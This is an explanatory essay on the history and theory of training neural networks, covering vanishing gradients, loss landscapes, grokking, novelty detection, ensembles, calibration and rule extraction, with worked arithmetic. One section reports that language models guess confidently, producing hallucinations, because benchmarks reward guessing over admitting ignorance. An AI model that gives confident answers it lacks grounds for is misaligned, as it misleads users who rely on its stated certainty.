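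If the factors are greater than 1, the gradient explodes instead. *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2013) covers both vanishing and exploding gradients. Engineers now commonly deal with exploding gradients by shortening any step that is too long.

### How deep networks became trainable

The rectified unit removes the factor of 0.25 because its slope is 1 when it is on. But it passes back no gradient when it is off, and in a typical layer about half the units are off for a given input. If each layer has m units and the starting weights have variance v, each layer multiplies the squared size of the gradient by about mv/2. With v = 1/m, the gradient shrinks by a factor of 32 over ten layers and by about 33,000 over thirty. With v = 2/m, the gradient stays about the same size. Kaiming He and his colleagues at Microsoft proposed this starting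 variance in 2015.

Later that year they reported that a plain network with 56 layers had a higher training error than one with 20. Overfitting cannot explain a higher training error. The deeper network could have matched the shallower one by passing signals unchanged through its extra layers, but training failed to find that solution. They therefore added skip connections, so that a block of layers with input x outputs x + F(x) instead of F(x). The factor for one block is then 1 + F′. If F′ is 0.01 in each of ten blocks, the product is about 1.1, while without skip connections it would be 10⁻²⁰. With this change they trained a network of 152 layers on ImageNet and one of 1,202 layers on CIFAR-10.

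The arithmetic is consistent with Hochreiter's remark that shortcuts slow the loss of the error signal. But Kaiming He and his colleagues doubted that vanishing gradients had caused the trouble in their plain networks, which already rescaled their signals at each layer. Skip connections became almost universal even though researchers had not agreed on an explanation of everything they do.

### Do large networks have good landscapes?

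By the 2010s, people training large networks found that different random starting weights usually gave similar results. In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2015) tried to explain this with the spin glass, a physics model of a magnet whose atoms point in irregular directions. In this model, the lowest local minima lie in a narrow band just above the best possible value, and the number of minima outside the band falls exponentially as the network grows. Training would therefore almost never leave a large network in a poor minimum, though it might leave a small one there.

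To get this result, Choromanska and colleagues relied on assumptions they call "possibly unrealistic". In a network with three hidden layers of 100 units, each input reaches the output along a million paths. The model gives every path its own independent random input, as if one pixel had a million unrelated brightness values. It also assumes that every path is equally likely to be active. Choromanska and colleagues found similar behaviour in simulations of real networks, where poor minima became rarer as the networks grew, but these results support the conclusion more than the explanation. They also argued that the global minimum often leads to overfitting, but many networks reach almost zero training error and still predict well.

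Others soon constructed examples in which training fails. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2017) cites examples from 2016 in which a random start almost certainly lands near a bad minimum when there are many inputs. The 2017 paper considers a more natural case, with normally distributed inputs and answers generated by a network of the same size as the one being trained. Poor minima exist in this case too, and gradient descent often finds them. Adding a few hidden units made them much rarer, which agrees with Lawrence and colleagues' 1996 experiment.

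According to notes for a University of Edinburgh course, the intuition is that a larger network has many more settings with a low error, so one is easier to find. The notes add that this is difficult to make rigorous.

### A proof for very wide networks

For very wide networks there is a proof that training succeeds, even if the surface contains poor minima somewhere. It uses lazy learning, in which each hidden unit changes so little that the network's answers depend almost linearly on the changes in its weights. Let e be the list of errors on the training examples. With small steps, it changes at the rate

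de/dt = −Ke

where K is a table of numbers, one for each pair of examples, that measure how much correcting one example also moves the answer to the other. This is the neural tangent kernel. In a wide enough network it hardly changes during training, and if no combination of errors has a rate of zero, all of them shrink exponentially.

Suppose there are two examples, and K is 1 between each example and itself and 0.8 between the two. The part of the error they share shrinks at the rate 1.8, and the difference between their errors shrinks at the rate 0.2. The shared part falls to 1% of its initial value after 2.6 units of time, but the difference takes 23. The network therefore first learns what the examples have in common. If the two inputs were identical but had different labels, the difference between their errors would never shrink.

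Simon Du and colleagues published one of the first of these proofs in 2018. The number of hidden units it requires grows as the sixth power of the number of examples, and exceeds 10²⁸ for 50,000 pictures. Later proofs need far fewer units, but the larger objection remains that networks in use learn features, which changes K. The proof therefore answers Breiman's question only for networks unlike those in use. It also works for random labels, so it cannot explain generalisation.

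### Steps that are too large for the theory

At the edge of stability, training keeps making progress even though the largest curvature of the loss stays near 2/η, the stability limit for gradient descent with step size η. The usual guarantees for gradient descent do not cover this case.

The two-weight network shows one way this can happen. Let r = s − ab be its error. One step changes a to a + ηrb and b to b + ηra, and a little algebra gives

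new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²r²) × old (a² − b²)

With very small steps, η² is negligible and the imbalance between the weights stays the same. With large steps, each overshoot reduces the imbalance, whether r is positive or negative. At a perfect fit the largest curvature is a² + b², which is smallest when the weights are balanced. For s = 1, both a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 fit perfectly, but the first has a curvature of 2 and the second about 100. With η = 0.05 the curvature limit is 40, so training cannot settle at the second setting. If it overshoots without diverging, it moves towards more balanced weights.

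A similar effect holds the curvature down in larger networks, but the example does not explain why the curvature first rises to the limit. With small random batches, the curvature often stays below that limit. Even so, researchers found the edge of stability by measuring ordinary networks during training, whereas the spin-glass model and the kernel proof replace those networks with simpler ones.

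### When to stop

Breiman's fourth question had a partial answer in the 1990s, when several people noticed that early stopping acts much like weight decay. Suppose the error surface is a bowl and the weights start at zero, and let t be the number of steps times η. In a direction with curvature λ, gradient descent moves the weights a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of the way to the best fit by time t. Weight decay of strength α lets them go a fraction λ/(λ + α) of the way. The two fractions are similar if α = 1/t, as the table shows for the three curvatures from the example of MacKay's formula.

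| Curvature λ | Early stopping, t = 1 | Weight decay, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1.64 | 1.50 |

The last total is MacKay's effective number of parameters, so stopping training early limits that number without removing any weights. In a real network the curvatures change during training, so the correspondence is only approximate.

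It also helps to explain the conflicting reports. Stopping early gains little if the data determine most of the weights well, but it can matter a lot when examples are few or noisy. Lawrence and colleagues mention experiments in which networks with up to 256 weights overfitted strongly on small training sets. In 1998 Lutz Prechelt compared stopping rules in 1,296 training runs on 12 problems. Rules that stopped training later lowered the test error by about 4% on average but took about four times as long.

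### Flat minima and how to measure them

Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1997 that training should look for flat minima, which are wide regions of weights where the error stays low. Weights in such a region can be written with fewer digits, which makes the network simpler in the sense of the compression bounds. The idea returned in 2016, when Nitish Keskar and colleagues reported that training with large batches led to sharper minima and worse test results than training with small ones.

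A year later, Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected that the usual measures of flatness depend on how one writes the network down. The settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 have very different curvatures, but they give the same answer to every input and must generalise equally well, so curvature alone cannot explain generalisation. The same is true of networks of rectified units, where multiplying the weights into a unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 does not change the network's output.

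Researchers then devised measures of sharpness that ignore such rescaling, but the evidence remains mixed. A large comparison in 2019 found some sharpness measures among the better predictors of test error. In 2023 Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues found little relation between sharpness and generalisation in several modern settings, and in some of them the sharper networks did better on unfamiliar data. Sharpness correlated more closely with the step size than with generalisation. Flat minima may be partly a by-product of training with large steps, which can help generalisation for other reasons.

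### Improvement long after a perfect fit

Grokking is when a network begins to generalise long after it has fit its training data. It means that a validation set can mislead people about when to stop training. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small network on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around at 97 as hours do at 12, using half of all possible problems. The network got nearly all the training problems right within 1,000 steps but needed almost a million to do as well on the other half. It showed little sign of generalising in the first 100,000 steps, and an ordinary stopping rule would have ended training long before it generalised.

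One explanation relies on weight decay. Once the training error is almost zero, weight decay causes most of the remaining change in the weights, and it favours a general rule over a memorised list if the rule needs smaller weights. Weight decay acts slowly. With a step size of 0.001 and a decay strength of 0.01, a weight that nothing else affects takes about 69,000 steps to halve.

But some networks show grokking without weight decay. Another explanation is that the network first fits the data by lazy learning and only later learns useful features. Large starting weights favour the lazy phase, and experimenters have shortened the delay by starting with smaller weights. Both explanations come mainly from small, artificial tasks, and neither gives developers a general way to tell whether a network will improve later.

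### Training large models

Developers of large language models now usually set the length of training in advance, based mostly on their computing budget, and gradually reduce the step size towards the planned end.

Theory helps most with choosing the step size, η. Adam, the common variant of gradient descent, moves each weight by about η per step, however large or small the gradient is. A hidden unit with m inputs of size about 1 adds up m such changes, and because they tend to push in the same direction, its total changes by about mη. With 256 inputs and η = 0.004, the total changes by about 1. With 4,096 inputs it would change by about 16, which is why μP, the method for transferring settings between widths, makes η 16 times smaller. In 2022 Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million weights and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion. The large model did better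 than the published results for a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning used 7% as much compute as training it.

The basic rule covers width. Changes in depth, batch size or training length need further rules, which are less settled, and μP does not determine which architecture or data mixture to use. Simon and colleagues still list eliminating such settings as an open problem.

Engineers also deal with many failures as they arise. While Google was training PaLM, a 2022 model with 540 billion weights, the loss jumped suddenly on about 20 occasions. Each time, the team went back about 100 steps and skipped a few hundred batches of data. The same batches caused no jump when the team used them from a different starting point, so the data alone was not the cause. In 2025 Moonshot AI reported no such jumps in training Kimi K2. Its engineers had seen certain internal scores grow out of control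 in other runs, so they added a rule that shrinks the weights producing those scores whenever the scores pass a fixed limit.

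## Whether a network can tell when its answer is unreliable

A trained network produces an answer for every input, however strange. Around 1990, Mark Kramer and James Leonard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology encountered this problem in fault diagnosis, where the inputs are measurements from a chemical plant and the output is the likely fault. They reported that networks behaved anomalously on inputs unlike their training examples.

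Even a single unit can be most confident where it has no data. Suppose one fault gives readings of about −2 and another gives readings of about 2, and the unit computes the probability of the second fault as 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the reading. The probability is 0.88 for x = 2 and 0.999999998 for x = 20, which is ten times as far out as any example. Yet a reading of 20 may come from a broken sensor or from a fault that nobody has recorded. Later networks have the same defect. In 2019 Matthias Hein and colleagues proved that networks of rectified units usually approach 100% confidence as an input moves away from the data in a straight line.

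Barnard and Wessels (1992), in *Extrapolation and interpolation in neural network classifiers*, replied that Kramer and Leonard had found a mismatch between the application and the technique, not a deficiency in the network. Some applications need interpolation between known examples, while others need extrapolation beyond them. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't solve the plant operator's problem. A plant can develop new faults, which may produce readings that fall outside the old ones, and the operator needs a warning when that happens.

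### Measuring the training data near an input

Leonard, Kramer and Lyle Ungar published such a warning system in 1992, the validity index network. Their patent on the design, *Method and apparatus for pattern mapping system with self-reliability check*, distinguishes two ways an answer can be unreliable. The training data may include too few examples near the input, or it may include enough but the network fitted them badly.

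The design uses radial units, each with a centre and a width σ. A unit's response to an input at distance d from its centre is roughly e^(−d²/σ²). This falls towards zero in every direction away from the centre, whereas an ordinary unit responds to everything on one side of a boundary. A clustering algorithm places the centres among the training inputs, the distances between neighbouring centres determine the widths, and linear regression finds the output weights.

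The network then needs a few extra numbers from the training data. For each unit h, adding up its responses to all the training examples gives the effective number of examples near it. Dividing this by the total number of examples and by the volume the unit covers gives a local density ρₕ. For a new input x that produces the responses aₕ, the estimated density of training data is

ρ(x) = Σ aₕρₕ / (Σ aₕ + 1 − max aₕ)

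The error bar comes from cross-validation. The designers divide the examples into groups, leave out each group in turn, and train a network on the rest, so that every example has an error from a network that was not trained on it. From the spread of these errors near unit h, they calculate a 95% confidence limit CLₕ. The limit for a new input is the weighted average Σ aₕCLₕ / Σ aₕ.

Suppose two units have densities of 0.5 and 0.2 and confidence limits of 0.1 and 0.3. An input close to the first produces responses of 0.8 and 0.1. Its density is 0.42/1.1, or 0.38, and its error bar is 0.12. An input far from both produces responses of 0.01 and 0.002. Its density is only 0.005, but its error bar is still 0.13, because the error bar is a weighted average that depends only on the ratio of the responses. The design reports both numbers because the error bar alone would not show that the second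 input is far from both units.

Kramer and colleagues tried the method on a curve with training points between −1 and 1. They set the threshold at the lowest density found at any training point, and the network flagged inputs below −1.1 and above 0.99 as extrapolation. When they added noise that grew with x, the error bars widened as x increased. They also tried the method on a simulated chemical reactor, with 114 examples, and on a small diagnosis problem with two measurements.

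All these tasks had few input variables, and the distance between two inputs was a sensible measure of their similarity, but this is often not true of images. In the argument between LeCun and Vapnik, a copy of a vertical stroke shifted by one column was further from the original than a blank page was. A validity index computed from the pixels would therefore rate the blank page as more familiar than the shifted stroke.

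### Reconstructing the road

Pomerleau used ALVINN's small hidden layer to warn when a picture might lead to an unreliable answer. He added a second set of 960 output units, one for each point of the camera picture, and trained the network to reproduce its input there while also producing the steering direction. Both sets of outputs depended on the same few hidden units, which could not carry every detail of a picture. Training therefore made them represent what the training pictures had in common, such as the position of the road edges. The network should then do worse at reproducing a picture with other features.

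To compare the input I with the reconstruction R, he computed their correlation over all the points,

ρ(I, R) = (mean of I × R − mean of I × mean of R) / (σ_I σ_R),

where the σs are the standard deviations of brightness. He called 1 − ρ the reconstruction error. For a picture of four points with brightnesses 0, 0, 1, 1, the reconstruction 0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 has a correlation of 1, since only the brightness and contrast differ. The reconstruction 0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0.6 has a correlation of 0. Pomerleau wanted this tolerance because the overall brightness of the reconstruction could be wrong even on a familiar road.

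He tested the method on a quarter of a mile of road that began as a single lane and became a two-lane street, using a network that had seen only single-lane roads. The reconstruction error rose and fell with the steering error, with a correlation of 0.92. That is a high correlation, but the test was small. Some of the correlation may only reflect that both errors were low on the single-lane section and high on the two-lane section, so it is weaker evidence that the method can pick out individual bad answers on one type of road.

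The measure was still useful. The van slowed down when the reconstruction was poor, and the navigation program used a sudden rise in the error near an expected junction to detect that the van had reached it. Pomerleau also ran several networks side by side, each trained on a different kind of road, and let the one with the best reconstruction steer. This let the van drive on one-lane, two-lane and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour. Unlike competing methods, which only ranked the networks against each other, the measure was absolute, so it could also show that none of them suited the road.

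Pomerleau explained that the method worked because the network had few hidden units and he had trained it on a narrow range of situations. A larger network with broader training might reproduce almost any picture, familiar or not. Pomerleau himself worried instead that reproducing the whole picture might use up the hidden units' limited capacity on irrelevant detail and worsen the network's steering. He had not observed this, but he proposed using separate hidden units for the reconstruction if it happened.

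### The density of the inputs

Christopher Bishop, a physicist who worked on networks for industry, treated the problem statistically. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), he wrote that a key obstacle to industrial applications was the difficulty of showing that a network would stay reliable in routine use, and that novel inputs were an important source of error. His procedure measures how novel an input is, and he tested it on monitoring pipelines that carry oil mixed with other fluids.

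The training error is a sum over examples. If one example in a thousand comes from some region of the inputs, that region contributes about a thousandth of the sum, so errors there have little effect on training. The probability density p(x) of the training inputs is therefore a natural guide to reliability. The designer estimates p(x) with a separate model, chooses a threshold, and rejects the network's answer for any input whose density is below the threshold.

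Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, applied the same principle to medicine. They modelled normal recordings as a sum of bell-shaped distributions, adding another whenever the existing ones did not cover the data, and used the model to detect epileptic seizures. The threshold for adding a distribution during training also served as the threshold for novelty afterwards, so there was one fewer number to choose by hand.

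### What happened to these methods in deep networks

A density model of the 1990s could describe a few measurements but not a colour photograph. Deep networks could later describe photographs too, and Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested Bishop's proposal on them in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow, a deep network that computes an exact density for any picture, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. They then tested it on photographs of house numbers, which were not in its training data. The results are in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density.

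| Glow trained on | Familiar test pictures | Unfamiliar test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Pictures of clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

The unfamiliar pictures had the higher density in both cases. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference of 1.075 bits per dimension means that a typical house number got a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical familiar picture. A density threshold would have rejected the familiar pictures and kept the house numbers. Two other kinds of deep density model had the same fault, and stopping the training earlier did not help. However, Glow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 pictures the higher density.

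Part of the explanation is that in spaces with many dimensions, the point of highest density can be far from typical samples. Take 3,072 independent inputs, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The density is highest when every input is zero, which corresponds to a plain grey picture, but such a picture practically never occurs. If an unfamiliar kind of picture has the same mean and a variance of only 0.25, its log density is higher on average by (1 − 0.25)/2 = 0.375 per input, or about 1,150 in total. Nalisnick and colleagues analysed a simplified version of Glow and likewise traced the effect to the means and variances of the two sets of pictures, together with the shape of the model's density.

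This suggests rejecting inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) describes such a test, which is applied to small groups of pictures, and reports a case in which it could not work. When Glow was trained on celebrity faces, the densities of CIFAR pictures were closer to the training average than those of new faces, so any threshold that rejected the CIFAR pictures would also have rejected the new faces.

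*Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) uses a modified form of reconstruction. It starts from Pomerleau's assumption that a network with a narrow middle layer should fail to reproduce unfamiliar pictures. This assumption can be wrong even for a tiny network. Suppose a network has two inputs and one linear hidden unit, and its training points all have two equal inputs between −1 and 1. It reproduces (0.5, 0.5) perfectly, but also (10, 10), which is far from all its training data. The paper therefore also measures distance from the training data in the hidden layer, in units of the data's spread there. Adding this measure, called the Mahalanobis distance, often improved detection. Kramer and colleagues had considered the same distance for raw inputs in 1991 and thought it poor for data in several separate clusters.

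Of the three methods, density fared worst as networks grew, because the more powerful model gave precise but wrong answers. Distance to the training data became more useful once researchers measured it using learned features, where a shifted stroke can be close to the original.

### Error bars and ensembles

The Bayesian view of networks supplies another kind of warning. In MacKay's framework, many settings of the weights remain plausible after training, and the error bar measures how much their answers differ. Let g be the rate at which the answer to a particular input changes with the weights in one direction, and λ the curvature of the error in that direction. The variance of the prediction is approximately

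1/β + Σ g²/(λ + α),

where 1/β is the variance of the noise and α the strength of weight decay. For the earlier network with curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01 and α = 1, an input whose answer depends only on the first direction, with g = 1, adds 1/101, or about 0.01. One that depends only on the third adds 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The error bar is wide when an answer relies on weights that the data never determined.

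The formula assumes that the model and the prior are right, which matters a great deal far from the data. Once an input is extreme enough to put every S-shaped hidden unit on the flat end of its curve, making the input more extreme hardly changes g, so the error bar stops growing.

Ensembles need less mathematics. In 1990 Lars Kai Hansen and Peter Salamon proposed training several networks on the same task from different starting weights and letting them vote. If five networks are each wrong on 10% of inputs, and their mistakes are independent, a majority is wrong on

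10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or fewer than 1%. Real mistakes are not independent, because some inputs are hard for every network. But disagreement still indicates which answers to doubt.

In 2016 Balaji Lakshminarayanan and two colleagues at DeepMind applied the idea to deep networks, averaging the probabilities produced by about five networks in what they called a deep ensemble. Three years later, researchers compared several methods on pictures and text that differed increasingly from the training data. Deep ensembles did best on most measures, but all the methods got worse as the data changed.

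The spread of an ensemble's answers reveals variance but not bias. When the three networks in the earlier example steered 4, 6 and 8 degrees, their answers didn't reveal that the average was one degree too far to the right. Networks trained on the same road with a ditch on the right might all come to rely on the ditch, and could then agree on a wrong answer.

### Calibration

Many networks that sort inputs into classes already output a probability for each class. The highest one serves as the network's confidence in its answer. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 are correct.

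The usual measure, the expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose 60 answers have a confidence of 0.9 and 48 of them are right, while 40 have a confidence of 0.6 and 24 are right. The first group has a gap of 10 percentage points and the second has none, so the error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points. A low error does not make the confidence useful, because a network that guessed among ten equally common classes and always gave a confidence of 0.1 would be perfectly calibrated.

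In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues compared two networks trained on the same pictures. One was LeNet, LeCun's five-layer design from the 1990s, and the other was a 110-layer ResNet, which uses skip connections.

| Pictures | Network | Calibration error | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 3.02% | 0.93% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 4.6% | 0.83% |
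| CIFAR-100 | LeNet | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53% | 1.26% |

The deep network was more accurate but far too confident on the CIFAR-100 images. Guo and colleagues found that calibration worsened with depth and width and improved with weight decay, though they did not claim to have proved the cause. They suggest that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident. In one run, this rising confidence increased the loss on test images while the classification error fell from 29% to 27%.

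The repair in the last column divides all of the network's class scores by one number T, the temperature, before the network turns them into probabilities. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 without the repair, and 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 with T = 2. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. An engineer chooses T to fit a set of held-out examples, which must come from the same source as the inputs in use.

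Later work weakens the contrast between old and new networks. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) cautions that the contrast is not a general finding and that 50-layer ResNets usually do well on calibration tests. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that most image models are slightly overconfident on familiar data and become more overconfident as the data grow less like the training set. Temperature scaling did not remove that trend. Kramer and Leonard's complaint therefore still applies where the particular defect that Guo and colleagues found is absent, and it concerns inputs unlike the training data, for which a warning matters most.

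Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, got encouraging results from two language networks that had learned from large amounts of general text before engineers adapted them to particular tasks. Both were calibrated on familiar data, and on harder data from other sources their calibration error was up to 3.5 times lower than that of simpler networks.

### Language models before and after preference training

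Developers train a base model, which has only learned to continue text, to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 found that its calibration error on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.7% before this training to 7.4% after it. Bigger models could still be much better calibrated than smaller ones. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reported that when GPT-4 gave a medical exam answer a probability of about 0.96, the answer was right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5, at the same probability.

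The change follows from what each stage rewards. Suppose that 70% of the relevant texts give answer A to a question and 30% give answer B, and let q be the model's probability for A. The average loss of a base model is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.7, so training pushes the probability towards the true frequency. If the model instead earns one point whenever its answer matches, the average reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q. This is highest at q = 1, and the model should always answer A. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the base model, which limits the effect without removing it.

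*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) examines free-form answers, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The method draws many answers to a question, groups them by meaning, and takes the largest group's share as the confidence. Base models that answered directly, without writing out their reasoning, were well calibrated by this measure, even those with under a billion weights. In one family of models, training on example answers mostly preserved this calibration. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, made it significantly worse.

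Since the base model keeps its calibration, engineers can use it to correct the finished one. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) does this without needing to know the correct answers, by adjusting the finished model's confidence to match a base model's on questions where the two give the same answer. The base model can come from another developer, which helps because companies seldom release their own. The first two rows of the table show the results. The other rows come from *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), in which models rated texts and stated their confidence in words or numbers. The study fitted a correction curve to 1,000 examples with known ratings.

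| Model | Task | Calibration error | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Multiple-choice questions | 21.2% | 7.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after preference training | Medical exam questions | 25.2% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Humour in edited headlines | 32.9% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | Sense of control in a text | 62.4% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | Sense of control in a text | 44.6% | 0.7% |

GPT-5-mini's calibration error of 62.4% is extremely large. Temperature scaling can lower a yes-or-no confidence only as far as 50%, and it still left an error of 35 points. This implies that the model was right about 15% of the time, with an average confidence of about 77% before scaling. Part of the error comes from the task, because people disagree about such ratings. GPT-5-mini is also a small model from 2025, and the most capable models of 2026 may do better.

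After the correction to 0.5%, the confidence is right on average but seems to contain almost no information about which answers are right. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), was 0.130 after the correction. Giving every answer a confidence of 15% would score slightly better, at 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.128.

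### Tests that reward guessing

A calibrated model can still write falsehoods. If a base model has never seen a certain person's birthday, it may spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, which represents its uncertainty correctly. But the user sees only one date drawn from the 365, and it is almost certainly wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) formalized this in a theorem about such confident falsehoods, called hallucinations. It also noted that later training tends to reduce hallucinations but makes models less calibrated.

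*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the theorem to cover questions and the answer "I don't know". The minimum error rate depends on how many facts appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in a large sample appear only once, about 20% of similar questions will concern people whose birthdays are missing from it. This estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing, works because the number of facts seen once indicates how many were not seen at all. A calibrated base model should then be wrong on at least about 20% of such questions. The argument applies to arbitrary facts, which a model cannot infer from other facts.

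A finished model can still decline to answer instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that models guess because tests reward it. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance.

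They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.9 the deduction is 9 points. A model that is 60% sure would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points and should decline.

In figures OpenAI published alongside the argument, its model o4-mini answered 24% of a set of short factual questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older model, o4-mini, scores higher on accuracy alone, but if each wrong answer loses a point, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model scores −4. These figures also weaken the argument a little, since OpenAI had evidently trained a model to decline more often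 before anyone changed the benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues show that the tests reward guessing, but they do not measure how much of the guessing the tests cause. That would take an experiment with models trained under different scoring rules.

### What counts as unfamiliar text

Bishop and Pomerleau could define a novel input because they knew the pipeline or road their data came from. Novelty is harder to define for a language model. Counting every sequence absent from the training data as novel would be useless, because almost every prompt longer than 20 tokens would qualify. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens, while developers train on perhaps 10¹³ tokens.

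A geometric definition of familiarity cannot identify unreliable answers either. It counts an input as familiar if it lies inside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), which LeCun co-wrote, argues that in spaces with many dimensions almost no new input lies inside the hull. The arithmetic is easiest for independent inputs. With 200 training examples, the probability that a new value of one input falls within the range of the old ones is 199/201, or about 99%. The probability that this happens for all of 960 inputs is 0.99005⁹⁶⁰, or about 0.00007. By this definition, networks almost always extrapolate, even when they work well. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022), Bonnasse-Gahot replied that the hull is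 the wrong criterion and that closeness to the training data is a better guide to accuracy. Kramer and colleagues had rejected the hull for the opposite reason, that it may contain large regions without any data.

Measuring how close a prompt is to the training text requires choosing which features to compare. A common riddle asks whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. Changing the lead to two pounds barely alters the wording but changes the right answer, and a model that has learned the riddle may still answer that they weigh the same. A request for someone's birthday is ordinary, so a detector of unusual prompts would not flag it, but the answer may be missing from the training text. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to reply only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

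The disagreement between those three answers was a usable warning, like a split vote in one of Hansen and Salamon's ensembles, but it required only one network. This warning fails when a model repeats the same mistake. In the same test, when asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts, though the correct answer is 1.

Another approach is to train the model to estimate its own reliability. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. The predictions were good for the kinds of question used in training and carried over in part to new kinds, but there the predicted probabilities were poorly calibrated.

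## Whether people can read what a network has learned

In the 1990s many users wanted to know what a network had learned before they relied on it. A warning that an answer was unreliable did not tell them what was wrong with it. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, wrote that it is hard to be confident that a network is reliable on real problems if people cannot understand its decisions. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, thought that networks might never reach their full potential unless they came with some kind of explanation. There was also a scientific motive, since a network might have found a regularity that nobody knew about. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, wanted people to be able to review such discoveries.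 All three papers were about rule extraction, which derives rules or a decision tree that imitates a trained network.

### From a unit to a rule

Towell and Shavlik took rules from the biological literature for recognising certain sites in DNA, translated them into units and starting weights, and used backpropagation to correct the weights from examples. They assumed that after training each unit was almost fully on or off, and that it still stood for the same thing as in the original rules. Under these assumptions, each unit is a yes-or-no condition that holds if the weights on its active inputs add up to more than its threshold.

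The existing method searched for every set of inputs that was enough to turn a unit on. A unit with n inputs has 2ⁿ such sets to check, and one of the DNA networks had 228 inputs. Towell and Shavlik avoided most of this search because training tends to leave the weights in loose clusters. In one of their examples, a unit has a threshold of about 11 and seven inputs, four with weights of about 1.1 and three with weights of about 6.1.

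The program first gives all the weights in a cluster their average value. Then it checks whether each cluster can affect the result. The four small weights add up to 4.4 at most. With one large input on, the total cannot exceed 6.1 + 4.4 = 10.5, which is below the threshold. With two large inputs on, it is at least 12.2, which is above the threshold. The small inputs therefore never affect the result, so the program deletes them. The remaining rule is that the unit is on if at least 2 of the 3 large inputs are on. Rules of this form give the method its name, M-of-N. In a whole network, the program also deletes clusters that never affected the result for any training example. It then retrains the thresholds, because the averaging and deleting will have changed some answers.

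Another unit in the paper has a threshold of 10, four inputs with weights of 5.1, and three with weights of 3.5. It is on in these cases:

- at least two of the first four inputs are on (10.2 or more)
- one of the first four and two of the last three are on (12.1)
- all of the last three are on (10.5)

Without the M-of-N form, a person would have to read 6 + 12 + 1 = 19 separate rules for this one unit.

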